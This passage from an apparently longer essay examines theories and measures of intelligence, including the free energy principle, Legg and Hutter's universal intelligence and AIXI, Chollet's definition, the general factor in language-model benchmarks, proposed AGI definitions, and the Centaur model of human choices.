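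This answer preserves the principle, but the explanation now depends entirely on the model we attribute to the creature. If a man leaves the dark room, we infer that his model predicted light, and if a cave fish stays, we infer that its model predicted darkness. If they had done the reverse, we could have attributed the opposite model to each.

Friston accepts that no experiment could refute the free energy principle, so by his account it is a framework rather than a testable theory. In a 2018 interview, he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics and said one can only ask whether measurable systems conform to it.

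Process theories based on the free energy principle are easier to test than the principle itself. In predictive coding, higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the errors. This could explain why the brain responds less to a picture the second time it appears, since an expected picture leaves less error. If so, the response should drop further when repeats are common. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues found this larger drop in human brain scans in 2008. In 2011 Dzmitry Kaliukhovich and Rufin Vogels recorded from individual neurons in monkeys and did not find it. The species and the measurements differed, so the second result doesn't refute predictive coding. Enough results like it would, but they would not count against the free energy principle.

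In pre-training, a language model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This has the same form as Friston's surprise. Describing pre-training as minimising surprise is therefore correct, but it does not help predict which questions the model will get wrong.

### Universal intelligence

Psychologists and AI researchers have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed these definitions into one sentence, in which intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

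Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent is *π*. An environment, *μ*, is anything, such as a game of chess, that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

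The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter argue that anyone who answers 10 is relying on Occam's razor, so a measure of intelligence should reward its use.

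The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can make some progress in almost any environment. Planning raises the score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb it for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Their measure counts total reward over time, so it favours the agent that climbs. Chen's objection that defining intelligence by reward favours greedy agents over patient ones therefore fails against them.

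Chen has a better objection about comparing people with machines. A program built to maximise a puzzle game's score will do only that, while a person may give up some points to enjoy the game more. The person's lower score could then reflect a different goal rather than less intelligence.

For example, suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and a maze with a complexity of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the guessing game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116, and B's is 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094, so A is more intelligent by this formula.

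However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. On a machine with a built-in instruction for generating mazes, the maze might take 3 bits and the guessing game 5. B would then rank higher, even though neither agent has changed.

| | Guessing game 3 bits, maze 5 bits | Guessing game 5 bits, maze 3 bits |
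|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.094 | 0.141 |

Legg and Hutter point out that complexity is nearly independent of the reference machine, because one machine can run another's programs using a fixed-length translator, which should be short between reasonable machines. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long text. But complexity is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

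### AIXI and the choice of machine

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI can't exist, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test, and propose an approximation. Anyone who runs such a test still has to choose the programming language for the environments.

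The choice of reference machine can matter as much as anything about the agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by constructing a "dogmatic" prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is a possible environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short program and so a very high prior probability. AIXI will then follow the policy unless the future reward it expects from doing so becomes extremely low. While it follows the policy, it can't find out whether deviating would really end its rewards.

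If the policy predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and gets only every third digit right, a dogmatic AIXI will do the same, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin. Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem, because a forecaster sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so a bad prior leads to only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that acts may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior.

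So an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on a test built with another, while almost any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter also examine the weaker claim that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They show that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, because for each policy there is an environment that rewards it and penalizes other policies. They conclude that AIXI, which Hutter invented, is a "relative theory".

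Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, but ruling them out requires a definition of a natural machine. They discuss one serious attempt, by Markus Müller in 2010, which failed.

Hutter and Legg still defend the framework. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which they co-wrote, describes universal AI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The report acknowledges that the choice of machine may be more than a minor theoretical problem. It also argues that training a large language model to predict varied text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, and that planning software or reinforcement learning might supply the rest of AIXI. By this argument, there may be no fundamental barrier between current methods and superhuman intelligence.

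Genewein and colleagues call their argument neither complete nor conclusive, and they list weaknesses in today's models, including continual learning and robust planning. The argument is an answer to the claim that prediction could *never* lead to general intelligence. But its result is about unlimited computing power and ideal training, so we can't use it to determine how far a finite model will get.

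### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, seem to rule out universal intelligence. Three days of weather, each wet or dry, can form eight sequences. If you predict the second and third days of each sequence, you make 16 predictions in total. You get 8 right if you always predict the same weather as the day before, and also 8 if you always predict a change. When every sequence counts equally, no rule can do better than another. The theorems extend this result to learning and optimisation in general.

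In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) use the theorems against Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which they call "not feasible". Legg and Hutter had already answered this argument by pointing out that their formula doesn't count every environment equally, so the theorems don't apply to it. Goldfeder and colleagues' better argument is that a system with finite energy can't become good at an unlimited number of tasks. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which is usable even if no system reaches the top.

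If no agent is better than another when every environment counts equally, any difference between agents' Legg–Hutter scores depends on how the score weights environments. Those weights depend on Occam's razor and on the choice of reference universal Turing machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who works with missing data would have reason to reject it. Suppose 100 patients try a drug, 80 report back, and 60 of those have recovered. The simplest assumption is that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others, which gives a recovery rate of 75%. But the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the missing patients recovered, and a doctor who treats 75% as established could choose the wrong treatment.

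*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the available resources. The main proof considers a system that does one task well and another badly. The system passes as an AGI if only the first task ever comes up, but fails if only the second does.

Majumdar goes further and claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can remove a system's status as an AGI. The proof doesn't support this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail on 5% of tasks and currently fails on none, changing 1% of the mix can't make it fail the test of breadth. Majumdar is right, though, that a definition has to state the mix. Legg and Hutter state one, provided they also name a reference machine.

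*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring a model's average performance over a stated distribution of tasks. This is Legg and Hutter's sum with practical weights in place of 2^(−K). An average can hide important differences, since one system may fail on trivial tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest ones, so the paper also looks at how success falls as difficulty rises. This is a sensible way to measure performance, but it doesn't explain why a model succeeds or predict what it will do on tasks outside the distribution.

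Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, reject the idea that generality has to be relative in this way. They argue that the human brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen plays chess poorly compared with a computer. Musk and Hassabis may be right about the idealised brain. But a laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so their criterion doesn't distinguish a general intelligence from an unprogrammed laptop.

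### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter don't care how an agent gets its rewards. They consider an imaginary machine that holds a gigantic table of ready-made answers, a case made famous by the philosopher Ned Block, and accept that it would be intelligent if it performed well enough. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, disagrees. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out his weights for the importance of different tasks, the idea is roughly

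intelligence ≈ average of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

The average covers a stated range of tasks at which the system reaches the required skill. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is what it learned from during training.

Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game with a generalisation difficulty of 10. Both have priors of 2, but the first needs 3 units of experience and the second needs 98. The first scores 10/(2 + 3) = 2 and the second scores 10/(2 + 98) = 0.1. A test of playing strength would rate them the same. Block's table would score very low, because all its answers count as priors.

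Legg and Hutter's measure does give some credit for fast learning, since an agent loses reward while it is still making mistakes. Chollet's measure also counts an agent's prior knowledge against it. Someone who would ask how much Clerk had read before calling it intelligent wants a measure that does this.

Chollet defines difficulty, priors and experience in terms of shortest programs, so his measure, too, is incomputable and depends on a reference machine. It is also hard to apply to a language model in practice, because nobody knows how much of the trillions of tokens in the model's training text should count as experience for a particular puzzle. The original ARC puzzles, which use small grids of coloured squares, avoid this problem by showing only a few examples and requiring only basic ideas such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra has two scores, is a later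 test in the same series.

Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This reading of "general" seems too narrow to me, because a definition that states its range is easier to test than one that claims to cover everything. Their alternative is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything *important* that humans can do. Until someone lists the important things, this definition has the same gap as the ones they criticise.

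### What generality costs

Newton's law of gravitation suggests that a theory can cover all systems and still make predictions about particular ones. The law applies to every object with mass, yet astronomers can use it to predict when a particular comet will return. They need the comet's position and speed, which they can measure long before it comes back.

A Bayesian account is both general and testable when researchers can measure the prior separately. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could look up how long people live before asking participants to guess lifespans, so their model made testable predictions about particular questions. McCoy and colleagues could estimate how probable a sentence was without giving GPT-4 the cipher. Theories of mind differ in whether researchers can make this kind of independent measurement for them.

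To predict a creature's behavior from the free energy principle, researchers need to know the creature's model of the world. They usually have to infer that model from the same behavior they want to predict. A process theory such as predictive coding can make predictions only because it adds claims about what particular parts of the brain do.

Universal intelligence is defined relative to a reference machine, which the researcher must choose because no measurement of an agent or its environment can determine the right one. Once the machine is specified, the formula gives definite scores, at least in principle, but choosing a different machine can reverse the ranking of agents.

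Very general theories can still set limits on what any system can do. Suppose we train a language model on letters drawn at random, each with a probability of 1 in 26. Its average penalty on new text of the same kind can't fall below ln 26, or about 3.26 per letter, however large the model is. This is a real prediction about Astra, but it applies equally to every other system, so it can't help us decide which system is more intelligent.

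## The general factor of intelligence and lists of abilities

Unlike Legg and Hutter, psychologists who build intelligence tests started with scores, found a pattern in them, and then argued about what it meant. In 1904 Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later research confirmed the pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Researchers have found a similar pattern in dogs, deer and orangutans.

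Spearman attributed the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests to a single quantity, which he called *g*. Psychologists now use *g*, or the general factor, to mean the statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores. Two recent proposals for measuring AGI draw on the research that followed, so it matters what *g* is and whether tests designed for people work on machines.

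### Extracting a first component

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation. We rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, and find that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, under the rule that the squared weights add up to 1. Here no test differs from the others in its correlations, so the best weights are equal and the sum is (x + y + z)/√3. Its variance is

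(3 + 6 × 0.5)/3 = 2.

The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2/3 of it, or 67%.

That share is less impressive than it sounds, because three completely unrelated tests would each account for 33%. The share also depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the share is [1 + (k − 1)r]/k, so twelve tests that correlate at 0.5 give only 54%. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside what is specific to each test and gives 50% in both cases. Percentages are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different methods or numbers of tests.

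In human data, the general factor (*g*) typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. It is also very stable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts education, job performance and health.

### A summary or a cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the first component, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the correlations. Spearman thought of the cause as "mental energy", and later psychologists suggested processing speed or the efficiency of a particular brain network. Nobody seriously disputes that the first component exists, but it could arise without a single cause.

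Godfrey Thomson described another in 1916. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 elements and each test adds up the strengths of 50 chosen at random, two tests will share about 25 elements, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component of three such tests accounts for 67% of the variance, the same as before, although none of the elements is a general ability.

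Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, holds that each test requires several mental processes, and that many different tests require some of the same ones, especially those that control attention. Someone with poor attention will therefore do badly on all of those tests, however good their other processes are.

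Interventions might show which of these accounts is right, which a single table of correlations can't do. If mutualism is correct, teaching a child to read better should later improve abilities that nobody taught. On Thomson's account, practice should help only with tests that use the practised elements. If there is one cause behind every score, changing it should shift all the scores, with the largest shifts on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly. These experiments take years with children but would be much quicker with language models, because a developer can train copies of the same model on different material.

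### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy

Some tests correlate with each other more than *g* can account for. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. In 1993 John Carroll published a large survey of factor-analytic studies and sorted the abilities those studies had found into three layers. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) hierarchy combines Carroll's scheme with the work of Cattell and his student John Horn.

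The general factor, *g*, is the top layer. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing, processing speed, and reading and writing. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities such as reading comprehension.

CHC describes how people's abilities differ, but it doesn't explain how anyone solves a puzzle. It may also leave out abilities that hardly differ between people. Sprinters need legs, but a factor analysis of their times would never reveal a "leg factor", because they all have two. A set of tests based on CHC could therefore fail to detect that a machine lacks an ability nearly every adult has.

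### Language models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac treated each language model as a person taking a set of tests, to find out whether the models have a general factor. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Their 12 tests were meant to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

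All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people. However, the four-ability structure that the researchers had predicted from CHC failed because it fitted the data only with negative variances, which are impossible. They then adjusted the structure to fit the data, which left the general factor and a single group factor that combined knowledge and reading.

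The general factor might be stronger in models for some mundane reasons. Many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so chance affected the scores less than it does on a short human test. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and tests of similar things correlate more. Many public models are also modified versions of the same few originals, so the sample is a bit like 591 people from a few families. Ilić and Gignac thinned the sample in three ways and got similar results each time, but they relied partly on the models' names, and common ancestry can't be fully determined from names.

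They leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning skill gained by studying the material. Krakauer overstates their conclusion when he says they settled on achievement. Their scores can't settle this, because a score doesn't show how much training text a model needed to reach it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger factor, explaining 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and interprets it as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

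Krakauer wanted to see whether the general factor changes over time. He collected results for 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the cells in his table are empty. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then left out the science benchmark and analysed four periods separately:

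| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest when every company was building bigger versions of the same kind of model, and that it weakened as companies began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use.

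But the last row rests on four models, too few for a significance test, so Krakauer calls that result purely descriptive. He calls his conclusions provisional because of the small samples, and his own checks suggest even more caution is needed. He randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, which destroys any real correlation between benchmarks, and one shuffle in twenty still produced a first component of about 64% or more. Chance has even more influence with four models, so the 64% in the last row could come from a weak general factor or from none at all.

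The fall from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods is better evidence, because it covers all five benchmarks and seven models in each period. Krakauer's tests found a general factor in both periods, but he did not directly test whether the two percentages differ by more than chance. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%. When most models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, small chance differences decide their order and correlations shrink, even if the models are no more specialised than before.

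He also reports that 7 of the 10 correlations between the core benchmarks are negative once the general component is removed, which he interprets as models getting better at one thing at the expense of another. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of how the general component is removed. The five benchmarks count almost equally in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then be above zero on some benchmarks and below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

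Even a very strong general factor would not show that any one model has general intelligence, because the factor describes how scores correlate across a group of test-takers. If every model answered every question correctly, the scores would not vary and there would be no general factor, even though each model would be highly capable.

### How a trend can imitate a general ability

Imagine a company that sells a new box of software every year, containing a chess program, a translator and a program that transcribes speech, each written by a separate team. All three programs improve every year. If we treat each year's box as a test-taker, later boxes tend to score higher than earlier ones on all three tasks. Suppose the yearly improvement accounts for half the variance in each score and the rest is independent random variation. Then each pair of scores correlates at 0.5, and the first principal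 component explains 67% of the variance, even though the programs share no code.

Krakauer checked for this by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores over time and subtracting it. This would leave correlations of about zero for the imaginary boxes, but for the 19 real models the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So the upward trend inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it.

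Training data could explain more of the correlation between scores on different subjects. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text that mix law, medicine and code. Suppose two companies release models in the same month, and one trained its model on twice as much text about every subject. That model will probably score higher on all of them, even if its network processes law and medicine completely separately. Companies also optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, and one that prepares for the mathematics benchmark will probably prepare for the coding benchmark too.

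Another possible explanation for the general factor is model size, measured by the number of weights. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it dropped to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score predicted by the model's size. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for size.

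His results support a weaker conclusion. An average correlation of 0.48 is still about as high as the human average. In his first analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. It split into two large factors when he rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom. The rescaling caused the split, rather than the inclusion of size, because the two factors accounted for 41% and 37% when he ignored size and 41% and 36% when he included it.

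Size also may not count as an alternative to *g*. If adding weights to a network improves everything it does, size is a single cause that raises all the scores, which is roughly what Spearman was looking for. But a larger budget could have improved all three programs in the box without giving them anything in common. Researchers would have to look inside the networks to decide between these possibilities for language models.

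### From a list of abilities to an AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten components from the broad abilities in CHC, adapt human tests to measure each one, and weight each at 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Both models did well on knowledge and poorly on storing long-term memories.

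This definition is much easier to apply than most, but the weights are a choice, and a system can get a high total despite a serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine components and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, as would one that fell slightly short of an educated adult on everything. The first might be useless as a colleague because it would forget everything you taught it by the next day. An average works better for people than for models with such uneven abilities, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the others.

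In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties that they expect a generally intelligent system to need. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. This framework, from Google DeepMind, does not reduce the faculties to a single total. Like the earlier formula by Legg, who co-wrote the paper, it concerns what a system achieves and leaves open how.

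Under the framework, a system would do several tasks for each faculty. Developers must not have seen the tasks in advance, and an independent party should check them. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, the percentage of these adults the system outperforms.

At the launch, half the faculties on the list still lacked good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues say they did not set out to write the "definitive account of all of cognition", and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their list. They suspect that a marked weakness in any faculty would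 leave a system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do, but say this still needs testing.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system whose profile is above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the system may match far fewer people on all ten at once. If people's scores follow a bell curve on each faculty and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is below the median on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore outscore only one person in eleven on all of them. Under these assumptions, also only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, so most people would not meet that standard.

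### Does a test measure the same ability in a model?

Both proposals compare models with people on the same tasks. This only works if the tasks measure the same abilities in both, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains it with a standard equation from test theory, which we can write as

x = a + bθ + e.

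Here *x* is the score on a question and *θ* is the person's ability. The number *a* is the score we expect when *θ* is zero, *b* is how much the score rises per unit of ability, and *e* is chance error. To compare two groups' abilities fairly, *a* and *b* must be the same in both.

Suppose English and French students take a reasoning test written in English. *b* is 10 for both groups, but *a* is 20 for the English students and 5 for the French students. An English student with an ability of 3 will score 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 on average, while a French student with the same ability will score 5 + 10 × 3 = 35. The gap comes entirely from the language. The test can still rank the French students against each other because *a* and *b* are the same for all of them. Similarly, a benchmark could rank language models correctly and still be useless for comparing them with people.

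A test can measure one ability in people and a different one in an AI system. People have to remember a string of digits to repeat it after hearing it, but a language model can copy the digits if they are in its input. Burnell and colleagues note that a test of historical knowledge similarly becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. They recommend giving people the same tools. This makes the conditions fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

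The clearest failures so far involve tests of personality and attitudes. In 2023 Florian Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes the relation was the reverse of the expected one.

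These results may not carry over to tests of ability, because agreeing with every item can distort a model's scores on a personality questionnaire but won't help it pass an algebra exam.

The evidence on ability is weaker and harder to interpret. Ilić and Gignac did not find the four abilities they predicted. Knowledge and reading merged in their results, but the two are also closely related in humans, correlating at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren. After Krakauer removed the general component from his data, school arithmetic grouped with coding, and competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science. The two mathematics tests did not group together as we might have expected, possibly because the tests grouped by difficulty, with the easier ones in one group and the harder ones in the other.

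Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on two of the ARC benchmarks with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that scored higher on ARC were not consistently rated higher on LMArena. We might expect a measure of something like human *g* to predict success elsewhere, but LMArena ratings are a poor test of this because people may vote for answers that are friendly or well formatted.

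A direct test would give the same questions to many people and many models, then compare people and models with the same total score. If the questions measure the same ability in both groups, roughly the same ones should be hard for both. If models fail questions that people find easy and correctly answer ones that people find hard, equal totals do not mean equal ability. Burnell and colleagues advise test designers to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. Since such tasks exist, a careful comparison would probably show many differences in which questions are hard for each group.

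## Centaur: predicting human behaviour without stating a mechanism

If people and language models find different questions hard, one remedy is to train a model on people's answers, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues described such a model, Centaur, in a 2024 preprint, and *Nature* published the final version of the paper in July 2025. Centaur usually predicts people's choices in psychology experiments better than the theories psychologists wrote for those experiments. But nobody built a theory of the mind into it, and cognitive scientists disagree about how much they can learn from it.

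### How the team made Centaur

The team first compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making. The researchers turned each participant's whole session into a text document. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The document contains the instructions and then, for each tree, its leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed, and the points won or missed.

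They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They kept its 70 billion weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, 0.15% as many. Training applied the ordinary next-token penalty, −ln p, only to the tokens that recorded a person's choice. It therefore trained Centaur to predict the key a participant pressed, whether or not that was a good choice.

### How well it predicts

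The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. One was a new version of the two-step task, in which a participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant picks an alien, who may give them treasure.

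Suppose rocket A flies to the planet it rarely visits, and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever led to treasure will take rocket A again, while someone who thinks about where the rockets usually go will switch to rocket B. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, and people use a mixture of the two.

The table shows the average penalty on people's actual choices, so lower is better:

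| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, and a penalty of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

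Centaur had an advantage in the comparison because it could use a person's earlier choices to adjust to that person, while each specialised model had to use the same parameters for every participant. For the three-option task, the specialised model also had to use parameters fitted to a two-option task. Its score of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 that results from treating all three options as equally likely, so it was a weak baseline for that task.

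The logical reasoning result is harder to judge. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If participants in the study always chose among five answers, assigning each an equal probability would score ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

In all these tests, Centaur sees what a real person has done so far. Generating a whole session is harder because the model builds on its own earlier choices, so its errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues tried this with three experiments. On the two-step task, Centaur produced the same range of strategies as people, from purely model-free to purely model-based. In another, people had to predict the moves of either humans or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur, like the human participants, did much better with humans (64% correct) than with the agent (35%). Live Science's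 *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments, but in the preprint the figure comes from this one study.

Three experiments are a small sample. Musslick (2025) argues that a simulator should reproduce established effects across many tasks, including new ones, and concludes that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

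The team also used Centaur's internal activations to predict brain activity. In scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. In scans of five people reading sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, and the improvement was not statistically significant at any single layer. The first result suggests that fine-tuning made Centaur's activations more useful for predicting brain activity during a task similar to its training. It doesn't show that Centaur and the brain do the same calculation, because both could track the same rewards by different methods.

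### How the claim changed

According to Orr and colleagues, the original preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the *Nature* article uses the phrase "unified model of cognition" only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim with it. The title also changed from "a foundation model of human cognition" to "A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses.

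In an April 2025 revision of the preprint, the team already described turning Centaur into a unified theory as the *next* step. But Orr and colleagues report that the supplement to the *Nature* article still calls Centaur the first model to satisfy most of Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind.

### Could it fit behaviour that no human shows?

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur is on a path to a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition. They say Centaur could reproduce even patterns ACT-R rules out, such as memories that become easier to recall with time, and probably any other data with enough statistical regularity.

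*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that Centaur behaves in "wildly implausible" ways after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) includes critics' examples of Centaur recalling far more digits than people can and having superhuman reaction times. A language model can copy the digits, but the result shows that training on millions of human choices did not give Centaur a human memory limit.

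Centaur's failure to predict the artificial agent shows that the trained model doesn't fit everything equally well, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, whose objection is about the method. Suppose researchers invented 60,000 participants who remember long lists better than short ones and fine-tuned Llama on their choices. If the resulting model fitted these imaginary people as well as Centaur fits real ones, we would know that a good fit doesn't require data from a human mind.

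Orr and colleagues also applied Newell's twelve criteria to both the underlying network, which can be trained, and Centaur as released, with its weights frozen. By their count, the network meets five criteria, including learning from its environment. The frozen model meets three: using vast knowledge, coping with the unexpected, and using language. They add that coping with the unexpected is hard to judge without evidence independent of the training.

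The critics are right that a learning process differs from its finished product, but their claim that the frozen model doesn't learn is too simple. Centaur's predictions change as a participant's record gets longer, and in the two-step task they follow the participant's learning quite well, even though the model's weights stay fixed. Some of the critics also have a stake in the result, including Lebiere, co-author of the Newell Test.

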